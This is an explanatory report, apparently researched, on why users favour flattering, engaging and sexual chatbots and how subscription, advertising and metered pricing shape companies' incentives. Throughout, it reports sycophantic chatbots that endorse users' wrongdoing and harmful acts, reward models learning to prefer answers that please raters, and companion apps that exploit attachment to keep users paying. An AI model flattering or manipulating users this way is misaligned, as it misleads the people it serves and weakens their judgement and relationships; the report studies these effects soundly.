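# Why users prefer engaging, flattering and sexual chatbots, and how this shapes commercial incentives

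## What makes a chatbot engaging, and how do its makers earn money from it?

A chatbot is a program that replies to people's messages in ordinary language. The idea dates from 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a script that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that people confided in it anyway, which alarmed Weizenbaum. Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from large amounts of text. People use them to write, to program, to look things up and, often, to talk about their lives. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past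 year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

### From text to chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first pre-train a model on a vast body of text, teaching it to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions and may respond to one with five more. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step as training on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

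In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. It also learns to favour whatever raters favour, including answers that please them for bad reasons.

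Companies mix several such signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and says the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. Developers also adjust a chatbot's manner directly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) uses the industry term "character training" for techniques that shape how a model responds rather than what information it gives. A simpler tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

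According to Rijo, companion products add a persona, a memory of earlier conversations and a set of human-like cues to the language model. Court documents filed in Texas in 2024 listed the cues at Character.AI, a role-play service: typing indicators, an occasional "um" or "uh", and pauses like those of a person composing a reply. These cues make an answer feel as if it came from a person, without changing its quality.

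### What companies measure

Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively people use a product, as shown by their behaviour. Retention is the share of new users who are still using the product a set number of days after they first tried it. If 1,000 people first open an app on 1 March and 200 of them are still using it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 20%.

To find out whether a change raises either number, a company runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI tests candidate models this way on a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Because the assignment is random, the company can safely attribute a difference in behaviour to the change, but the test doesn't explain why the change had that effect. A person may come back because yesterday's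 answer solved their problem, because it didn't, or because they have nothing else to do that evening.

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, and Kirk and colleagues cite gambling and substance abuse as severe cases. Usage figures measure something close to wanting. Many chatbot experiments instead ask people how "engaging" they found a conversation, which measures liking rather than engagement in the behavioural sense.

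### Assistants and companions

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot sold for many tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is sold for a continuing relationship with a character, who may be a friend, a partner or a figure in a role-play. *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, Gill's policy paper on boys and young men, distinguishes the two by their design aims. Makers of companions want users to become attached as well as engaged, so the companions start conversations themselves, recall past ones, and present a quasi-person with a name and a face who signals care and loyalty.

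California and New York have both defined this category in law. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. New York's statute, which took effect the following month, is narrower. It covers only systems that retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Rijo points out that both laws classify a product by its function rather than its marketing label.

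In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68% of those who had used AI for company had used a general-purpose product, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship. How general assistants behave therefore affects more people than how specialist apps behave, though these figures don't account for how many hours each person spends.

### Sycophancy, and three things it is not

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Suppose a man writes that he promised his flatmate he'd be home to let the plumber in, went to the pub instead, and now thinks she is overreacting. A candid chatbot might reply, "She was counting on you and you said you'd be there. Apologise, and rebook the plumber yourself." A sycophantic one might reply, "You obviously needed a break, and it's healthy to listen to that. Her reaction sounds like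 it's about her own stress."

The second reply contains no factual error that anyone could look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They note that it can occur even when the chatbot contradicts the user's literal words, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you." The Decoder, a technology news site, described a real case from their study. Someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins "unfortunate".

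Dictionary entries gathered in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) define sycophancy as insincere praise of powerful people by someone who hopes to gain from it. AI researchers mostly leave out the motive and look only at the pattern of replies, but they have not settled which patterns count. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly agreed that open flattery qualifies, but they split over softened feedback and comforting omissions. The definition used can change how models rank. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether a model gives in when users dispute facts, but the least sycophantic on another that tests social validation. Agreement and praise also appear to be distinct within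 a model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats them as separate behaviours, and Ye and colleagues report that researchers can turn either up or down without the other.

People who argue about "addictive" or "flattering" chatbots tend to conflate four traits. The first is warmth, a matter of style, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability. The second is agreement, which concerns content and means that the reply endorses what the user believes or has done. The third is relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a bond, such as expressing feelings, disclosing a supposed inner life or showing personal interest in the user. The fourth is sexual content, which ranges from a plain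 answer about contraception to erotic role-play, in which a user and a chatbot write sexual fiction turn by turn, with the chatbot playing a character.

A chatbot can have any one of these traits without the others. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply is kind about the humiliation but still says that the earth is not flat. The paper's benchmark therefore scores sycophancy and emotional acknowledgement separately, so a correct but cold lecture no longer counts as a success. A chatbot can also agree without warmth, as in "Yes, that's right." A companion character can say it missed the user all day and then start a quarrel. A writing tool can produce an explicit story on request without expressing any affection for the user.

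Experiments can also separate these traits. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people imagine themselves in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that was either warm or machine-like in style, and either approving or disapproving in substance. Approval made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends; style had no significant effect on either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) similarly compared chatbots that had the same instructions on tone but different instructions on whether to affirm the user's views. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) independently varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it shifted its stance towards the user's, in an experiment on 224 people. Chatbots that shifted their stance gained trust when their tone was neutral but lost it when they also paid compliments,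 which suggests that flattery can make users notice that a chatbot is agreeing to please them.

Without intervention, though, the traits tend to occur together. When Kirk and colleagues increased relationship-seeking inside a model, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the lowest setting to 89% at the highest. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer and found that the warm versions made more factual errors than the originals. The gap widened to 11 percentage points when users stated a false belief. Versions trained on the same conversations in a cold style remained about as accurate as the originals.

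Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warmth is not to blame. When they retrained three smaller models on ordinary chatbot conversations without changing the tone, reliability fall about as much as it did with warm rewriting, or more. They attribute the decline to the mismatch between casual chat and factual tests. This is a good reason for caution about blaming warmth for errors in general, but it is weaker evidence about agreement with users. Their models gave the non-sycophantic answer less than 7% of the time before any retraining, so warmth could hardly make them more sycophantic. In a second experiment with better-matched data, models trained to be warm on every subject did worse on a test of honesty than models whose tone varied with the subject. Warmth and candour seem compatible if a model is trained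 for both.

### Ways of earning money

Every chatbot reply costs money because it uses computing power. Sellers recover that cost in five main ways, and each gives them a different reason to care how users behave.

| Way of charging | What the seller wants from the user |
|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The user should renew every month, and need not write much in between, because extra messages add cost and no income. |
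| Paid extras, such as virtual gifts or premium features | The user should keep wanting one more thing from the product. |
| Advertising | The user should spend time in the app and reveal interests that advertisers can aim at. |
| Charging by use, per minute or per unit of text | The user should use as much as possible. |
| Sales to businesses | The user should get enough work done for an employer, who pays the bill, to renew the contract. |

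Most companies combine several of these sources of income. Character.AI offered a free tier alongside a subscription at $9.99 a month. Rijo cites an estimate from the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% of companion chatbot users pay for a subscription, which puts companies under pressure to sell advertising. Specialist firms already place advertisements inside conversations. Extras and metered charges can put more pressure on users through their attachment to the chatbot. Gill describes offers to "pay to keep me close" after emotionally charged chats, and an influencer's AI girlfriend that billed by the minute.

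Gill concludes that companion services increase revenue by keeping people in the service, not by returning them to the outside world. This fits advertising and metered charges well. It fits flat subscriptions less well because, as at a gym, the most profitable subscriber is one who pays but rarely uses the service. Subscription sellers still have some reason to care about engagement, because people who stop using a product eventually stop paying for it, and free users have to form a habit before they will buy.

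### Choosing now and approving later

A person's immediate preference is what they choose or rate highly in the moment, and their reflective preference is what they endorse after thinking about it later. The man with the missed plumber may give the soothing reply a thumbs-up tonight but wish next week that the chatbot had told him to apologise. Ratings and A/B tests mostly measure immediate preferences. Kirk and colleagues argue that training on judgements of single conversations overstates how much people will keep approving of relationship-seeking chatbots. Cheng and colleagues see a perverse incentive, because their participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Their evidence that the incentive is commercial is what participants said about returning after one exchange, which is weaker evidence than measured retention.

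There is also a serious case for giving users what they choose. Adults often choose comforting, frivolous and erotic things, and many would stand by those choices however long they thought about them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, acknowledges that no single default can suit them all. A company that overrides its users' choices may be protecting them, or it may be wrong about what they need, and either way it may lose them to a rival. When does giving users what they choose in the moment also serve them, and what do developers gain or lose when it does not?

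## How many people want sexual or romantic conversation with a chatbot, and why?

Estimates of how much chatbot use is sexual range from under 0.1% of conversations on one service to well over half of the traffic on another. Both figures may be right, because the services allow different things and attract different people. Researchers also measure use differently, counting people, conversations, messages or tokens (the pieces of text, roughly three-quarters of a word each, that language models read and write).

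### What each figure counts

The highest figure is for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026, Grace Kay and Theo Wayt reported in The Information, a technology publication, that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other explicit uses drove well over half of Grok's overall traffic. The report, as quoted by Gruber (2026), based this on an estimate by two recent xAI employees. The estimate combines images, videos and conversation, and it is unclear whether "traffic" means visits, requests or computing load. Sexual material evidently accounts for much of Grok's popularity, but the estimate does not show how many people want to talk about sex with it.

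Pictures may well make up most of this sexual use. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, disclosed that xAI's models produced 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, according to Herald Business. Users also sent pornographic requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper, so the kind of model people use doesn't reliably indicate what they use it for.

A count of sexual images from the same period is much smaller. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, after xAI introduced one-click image editing. At 10 billion images a month, that would be less than 0.1% of the models' output. But the campaign group studied what Grok put on the social network X, so we can't use its figure to confirm or refute an estimate for the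 whole service. The figure also concerns a different demand, because undressing a real person in a photograph without her consent has little in common with writing a sexual story about an invented character.

Claude is at the other extreme. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classified conversations on Claude's consumer service and found that 2.9% were emotional or personal. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage such role-play, and the study excluded requests to write stories or fictional dialogue, both of which lowered the figure.

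In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. The classification had no category for sex and counted fiction as writing, so a request for an erotic short story would not have counted as role-play. The study also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People who write about sex have more reason than most to delete a conversation. The 0.4% is therefore probably too low an estimate of sexual use, and it probably understates demand even more because ChatGPT's rules restricted explicit material at the time.

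The researchers drew conversations at random and then took one message from each, so a role-play of 200 messages was as likely to be selected as a single question. Their percentages are therefore closer to shares of conversations than to shares of messages. Even 0.4% of the roughly 2.6 billion messages that consumers sent ChatGPT each day in June 2025 is about 10 million messages a day. The number would be higher if role-plays run longer than other conversations.

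OpenAI's newer *From asking to doing* (2026) still ranks practical guidance, writing and information-seeking above all other uses. It reports that images and other media are the fastest-growing use, making up 7.8% of messages, and it doesn't single out role-play. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the programming tool Codex. Including them would make personal conversation an even smaller share of total use.

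By contrast, Marc Zao-Sanders estimated in a well-known 2025 ranking that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that this estimate is unrepresentative, because Zao-Sanders collected his data by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. That seems right, since people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email.

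Role-play makes up a much larger share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from developers and individual users to more than 300 models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens handled by open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models handled about a third of all tokens on the platform by late 2025.

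Role-play is a much wider category than sex. Across all models on OpenRouter, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If the adult share was the same among open-weight models, sexual role-play made up about 8% of their tokens. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because the classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In a role-play app, those characters often contain the character's description, so the classifier could miss a story that turned sexual later.

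OpenRouter's later figures don't show whether role-play has kept its share. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, 26.5% of text requests on OpenRouter went to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models people had used mainly for role-play and casual chat a year earlier. But that figure covers requests of every kind, and DeepSeek's customers may now use its models for other purposes.

In a survey by Kirk and colleagues, a third of British adults said they had turned to AI for company or support. They were disproportionately young, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely to be among them. The survey question didn't mention sex, and it didn't separate people who had written to ChatGPT once after a funeral from people who say goodnight to an AI girlfriend every evening. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues asked more directly in *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a survey of American adults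 about chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. About 19% had ever chatted with one, and the share was higher among young men (31%) and young women (23%). Having tried such a chatbot is only weak evidence of wanting one.

| Source | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two xAI employees, on Grok | "Traffic", undefined | Well over half sexual, including images and videos |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, on open-weight models | Tokens | About 52% role-play, most of it not labelled adult |
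| Chatterji and colleagues, on ChatGPT | One message from each sampled conversation | 0.4% games and role-play |
| Anthropic, on Claude | Conversations | Under 0.1% romantic or sexual role-play |
| Kirk and colleagues, on British adults | People, past year | 33% for company or emotional support |
| Willoughby and colleagues, on American adults | People, ever | 19% with a simulated romantic partner |

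### Why the shares differ so much

Role-play can truthfully be reported as a small or a large share of a chatbot's use, depending on whether one counts users, messages or tokens. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ninety-five of them each send 10 messages a week, and each message and its reply together take 300 tokens. The other five are role-players who each send 200 messages a week, at 2,000 tokens per message and reply. The role-players are 5% of users, but they send 1,000 of the 1,950 weekly messages (51%) and account for 2 million of the 2.285 million tokens (about 88%).

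Long conversations also inflate token counts. A language model retains nothing between replies, so an app usually sends it the story so far with every new message. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a 20-turn story contains 10,000 tokens of text, but an app that resends the whole story every time will send and receive a total of 105,000. OpenRouter counts both input and output tokens. Programming requests are inflated too, because they often include more than 20,000 tokens of code. Token counts therefore overstate how common role-play is relative to quick factual questions, but probably understate it relative to coding.

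Demand also varies between services because people who want sexual conversation gather where it is allowed. Suppose 20,000 of a million chatbot users want erotic role-play, and they all use the only large service that allows it, which has 50,000 users. They make up 40% of that service's users but only 2% of the whole market, so its owners will see high demand for erotic role-play while their competitors see almost none.

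OpenRouter allows a fairly direct comparison between models, because the same platform and classifier cover all of them. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use on the platform, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the appeal of open-weight models for role-play partly to their weaker content filters. Price must matter too, since role-play uses many tokens and users usually pay for them themselves. Closed models still had about 42% of role-play late in 2025, down from about 70% in May.

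A substantial number of people have tried romantic conversation with a chatbot, but far fewer do it often. Those frequent users can make up much of the activity on a service that allows it. None of these figures measures how many people would start if every chatbot allowed it.

### What people want from it

Sexual pleasure is the obvious motive. It is harder to explain why people would seek it from a chatbot when pornography is plentiful online, and why so many want romance with little or no sex. The evidence is best for the appeal of freedom from judgement, which an experiment supports, and the pleasure of making things up, which is evident in users' behaviour. The evidence for other attractions is mainly correlations and users' own accounts.

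In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer was running the interviewer and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and showed more sadness. The interview was about health, not sex, but the effect ought to carry over to sexual conversation, where people fear judgement even more. Similarly, in *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 Replika users and found that people grew close to a chatbot they saw as accepting and non-judgmental.

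A chatbot's warmth seems to affect people's comfort with sharing personal information less than one might expect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' comfort with sharing averaged 68 on a 100-point scale, far above the other signs of attachment, and it was high even with the coldest versions of the chatbot. Part of the reason is that the conversation feels private because no human appears to be listening, although the company running the chatbot generally has the text.

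Users' behaviour suggests that many of them want fiction. Most of the role-play on OpenRouter looked like games and storytelling, and even the erotic part is often a story with characters, a setting and a plot. A reader who wants a slow courtship in a country house, without the scenes that spoil such books for her, can write the first line, get the second in a few seconds, and rewrite any character she finds dull. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly found this attraction in posts by people who worried about their chatbot use. The paper calls it the "AI Genie", meaning that users get exactly what they want with minimal effort. Research cited in the paper also found that creative expression and emotional support were among the main reasons teenagers started using Character.AI.

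Loneliness is associated with the use of companion chatbots. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and found that about 90% scored as lonely. Other studies that Shen and colleagues review link problematic use to loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, or chatbots may make people lonelier by replacing other company, and a survey taken at one time can't show which. The association is also weak evidence of interest in sexual conversation, since a lonely person may only want someone to talk to.

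Skjuve and colleagues found that relationships with Replika usually started superficially, out of curiosity, and deepened as users confided more. Some people form these relationships without looking for a partner. In *"My Boyfriend is AI"*, Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) analysed popular posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. In about 10% of posts, the user described a relationship that had grown unintentionally out of ordinary use, and in 6.5% the user described having looked for one. Most posts included neither description, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a count of people who currently want a romantic chatbot would miss some who later form a relationship with one unintentionally.

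Of the proposed reasons, constant availability has the weakest evidence. Users often praise companions for answering at three in the morning, but every chatbot does that. Availability may therefore explain why someone prefers a chatbot to a person, but not why they prefer a romantic chatbot to another kind.

### When the attraction becomes a problem

Getting exactly what one wants, at any hour and with no effort, can also become a habit that is hard to break. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities in which people described what they saw as addictive use. They distinguished three types. In "escapist roleplay", people lose themselves in invented worlds. In "pseudosocial companion" use, the chatbot takes the place of a friend or partner. In the "epistemic rabbit hole", people feel compelled to keep asking questions, which can happen with a general assistant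 and without any flirtation.

Sexual content came up in multiple cases, as did familiar signs of behavioural addiction, such as conflict with the rest of life and relapse after attempts to stop. The types also seemed to need different remedies. Replacing the habit with another activity appeared more promising for people absorbed in role-play, which makes sense if they miss having a story, because they can find other stories. Someone attached to a particular companion has no such substitute. The paper quotes Character.AI's account-deletion screen from 2025, on which the company warned departing users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

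These accounts describe what compulsive use is like for people who report it, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers searched for posts with words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so they were bound to find people who thought they had a problem. Critics argue that there is too little evidence that use impairs people's lives to call it addiction. A person who spends three hours a night on erotic fiction without it affecting their work may have a hobby rather than an addiction.

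### What Replika's users lost in 2023

The best-known test of how much people care about sexual conversation with a chatbot happened by accident at Luka, the company behind Replika. Luka had sold subscriptions for about $70 a year that let users make their companion a romantic partner, and its ads had promised racier material. By early 2023 it had roughly 250,000 paying subscribers. In January of that year, Vice reported complaints from users about unwanted sexual advances from their Replikas.

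At the start of February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, users in other countries noticed that their companions had stopped responding to sexual messages. Luka had not warned them. Companions that had responded to such messages for months now changed the subject, sometimes even in reply to a hug. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, told users that the new filters were for safety and would stay.

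Users on Reddit reacted with grief as much as anger. They wrote that their partners had rejected them or become someone else, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. One user, Travis Butterworth, told Reuters that his Replika, Lily Rose, had become a shell of her former self. Kuyda partly relented in late March, but only people who had joined before 1 February could return to the version of the app from the end of January, which included erotic role-play.

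Some of what users did suggests that they missed the sex rather than the partner. They had paid for a romantic product, and many complained like customers whose purchase had lost its main feature. Hanson and Bolthouse (2024) took the title of their study of the Reddit discussion from one such complaint, which compared the change to *Grand Theft Auto* removing guns or cars. Some users left for rival apps that still allowed erotic role-play, where a new chatbot could replace the sex but could hardly replace a companion of two years.

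De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found more evidence that users were mourning a partner than that they were annoyed at losing a feature. They studied what users wrote around the time of the change, then ran experiments. The users who mourned most, and who had the lowest opinion of the updated companion, were those who felt it was no longer the same individual. Companion users also said they felt closer to their AI than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

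Still, the two explanations overlap. For many of these users, sex was one way the companion showed affection, so removing it changed the character. The filter also blocked some ordinary tenderness, which made the change feel like a personal rejection. When Luka restored the old version, the sex and the old personality came back together, so users' relief doesn't show which they had missed. The people posting on Reddit were also the ones who minded the change, because subscribers who never used the erotic feature, or were glad to see it go, had little reason to post.

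When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some ChatGPT users grieved in much the same terms as Replika's users had, although OpenAI had never marketed ChatGPT as a sexual partner. Losing a familiar character can evidently cause such distress without any ban on sex. On balance, Replika's users seem to have mourned the partner they had lost more than the sexual conversation itself, so their distress is poor evidence of how many people want sexual chatbots in general. To measure that, a company would have to offer new users, who are not yet attached to a companion, a choice between two equally affectionate companions that differ only in whether they will talk about sex.

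## Why do people prefer chatbots that agree with them?

The appeal of agreement is easier to study than the appeal of sexual chatbots, because researchers can build two versions of one chatbot that differ mainly in whether they take the user's side. In most of these experiments, people rate the approving version above the disapproving one. Ordinary chatbots already tend to agree with users, and people show much less interest in one that agrees even more.

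Researchers first saw the preference in training data. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that human preference data can favour an answer that agrees with the user even when it is no more truthful (recounted in Naveed and Fain, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026). The finding did not show how ordinary users respond when a chatbot agrees with them about their own lives, or how that agreement affects them.

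### Approval against candour

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots approve of what their users do. They tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven open-weight. The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. Another 6,560 statements described harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. For each model, the researchers calculated explicit endorsements as a share of the answers that took a clear side.

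On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The researchers chose Reddit posts that the community had condemned, so the human approval rate for those posts was zero, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. On the ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of actions, so a gap of that size would put the models near 87%. That doesn't mean chatbots approve of nearly everything, because the median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

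The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. One was the 804-person experiment that varied both the warmth of a reply and its verdict on an imagined dispute. The four disputes came from Reddit, where the community had blamed the poster. GPT-4o had sided with the poster, and the candid replies took the community's view. A second experiment, with 801 people, used the same disputes but kept the wording machine-like. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them.

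In the remaining experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a live chatbot over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had modified one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and the other to be candid. They say they steered people towards minor and ambiguous conflicts, partly to spare participants distress and partly because people can still change their minds about such conflicts.

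The table gives the effect of approval compared with candour, in points on a seven-point scale. Every difference is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, warmth varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
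| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the chatbot's approval made people feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. Approval raised quality ratings by 9% to 15% across the experiments, and raised intention to return by 13% in both the live chat and the experiment on warmth. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% apologised or admitted fault after candid advice, compared with 50% after approval.

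People trusted the reply more and rated it higher when they believed that a human, rather than an AI, had written it. But this belief made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their view of the dispute.

These experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral version. The researchers had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they want to be flattered.

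### Pleasure, pride or a sensible inference

The simplest explanation is that agreement is pleasant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

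This experiment included the neutral option that Cheng and colleagues lacked, so dislike of criticism can't fully explain the preference for agreement. People weren't necessarily looking for comfort either. In a separate survey for the same paper, 228 people rated emotional support and reassurance about their strengths as much less important from an AI than from someone close to them.

Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference in politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants consistently chose chatbots that validated their views over ones that disputed them. They enjoyed the conversations because of the validation, but it was the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts that hardened their opinions.

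Agreement may also protect people's opinion of themselves. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people like to believe they are generous and honourable, and so seek out conversations that confirm it. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots strengthened people's belief that they were better than average in intelligence, empathy and other traits. But a three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one and found no significant effect of that kind.

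The results of Cheng and colleagues only loosely fit the explanation that people like approval mainly because it protects their self-image. If that were so, approval should matter most when people's own conduct is in question, but it raised ratings at least as much when they imagined being in someone else's dispute. A single written reply and an eight-turn chat are too different for a firm comparison, but people evidently prefer the approving answer even when their own behaviour isn't being judged.

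A third explanation, which doesn't depend on vanity, is that people who are confident of a view have good reason to think a source that shares it is competent. A well-informed source reports the truth, so people who are probably right should expect it to agree with them more often than a source that guesses. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro made this argument about information sources in 2006, and *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) restates it.

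Suppose a tenant is 80% sure that her lease lets her leave early. She asks a source she thinks is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a guesser, who is right half the time. From her point of view, the expert has an 80% chance of agreeing with her and the guesser a 50% chance. If the source agrees, the probability that it is an expert rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. If she had been 95% sure, disagreement would have lowered it to 9%.

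Her reasoning is sound only if the source reached its answer independently of hers. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the source is an expert, a guesser or a yes-man who always agrees. After it agrees, the probability that it is an expert rises only from 33% to 35%, while the probability that it is a yes-man rises to 43%. So agreement is good evidence of competence only for someone who doesn't suspect flattery. Batista and Griffiths argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) that even a rational user becomes overconfident if they assume the examples a chatbot gives them are unbiased.

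Experience may not correct the mistake. In the model in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, users check an answer less often when it is close to what they already believed. The tenant will probably look up the lease if the chatbot contradicts her. If it wrongly agrees, she may discover the error only when her landlord keeps the deposit.

There is good evidence that people read agreement as a sign of sound judgement. Participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that people often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford's account of that study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, adds that participants rated the approving and less approving versions equally objective. It suggests that the wording helps explain this, because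 the models rarely told users outright that they were "right". When one user admitted pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Sun's finding that agreement reduced trust when it came with compliments also fits this explanation. Compliments are pleasant and flatter the self-image, so they should have helped if either of the other explanations were right. But they also make a chatbot look less like an independent judge.

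Which explanation matters most probably depends on the subject. For personal problems, it seems to be feeling understood, since people who chose the affirming chatbot didn't think its advice was better. For politics and matters of fact, users' tendency to infer competence from agreement probably matters more. No experiment here separates all three explanations, but researchers could do so by having a chatbot agree with a view that the user holds confidently but takes no pride in, such as which of two bus routes is quicker.

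### Do people want more agreement than they already get?

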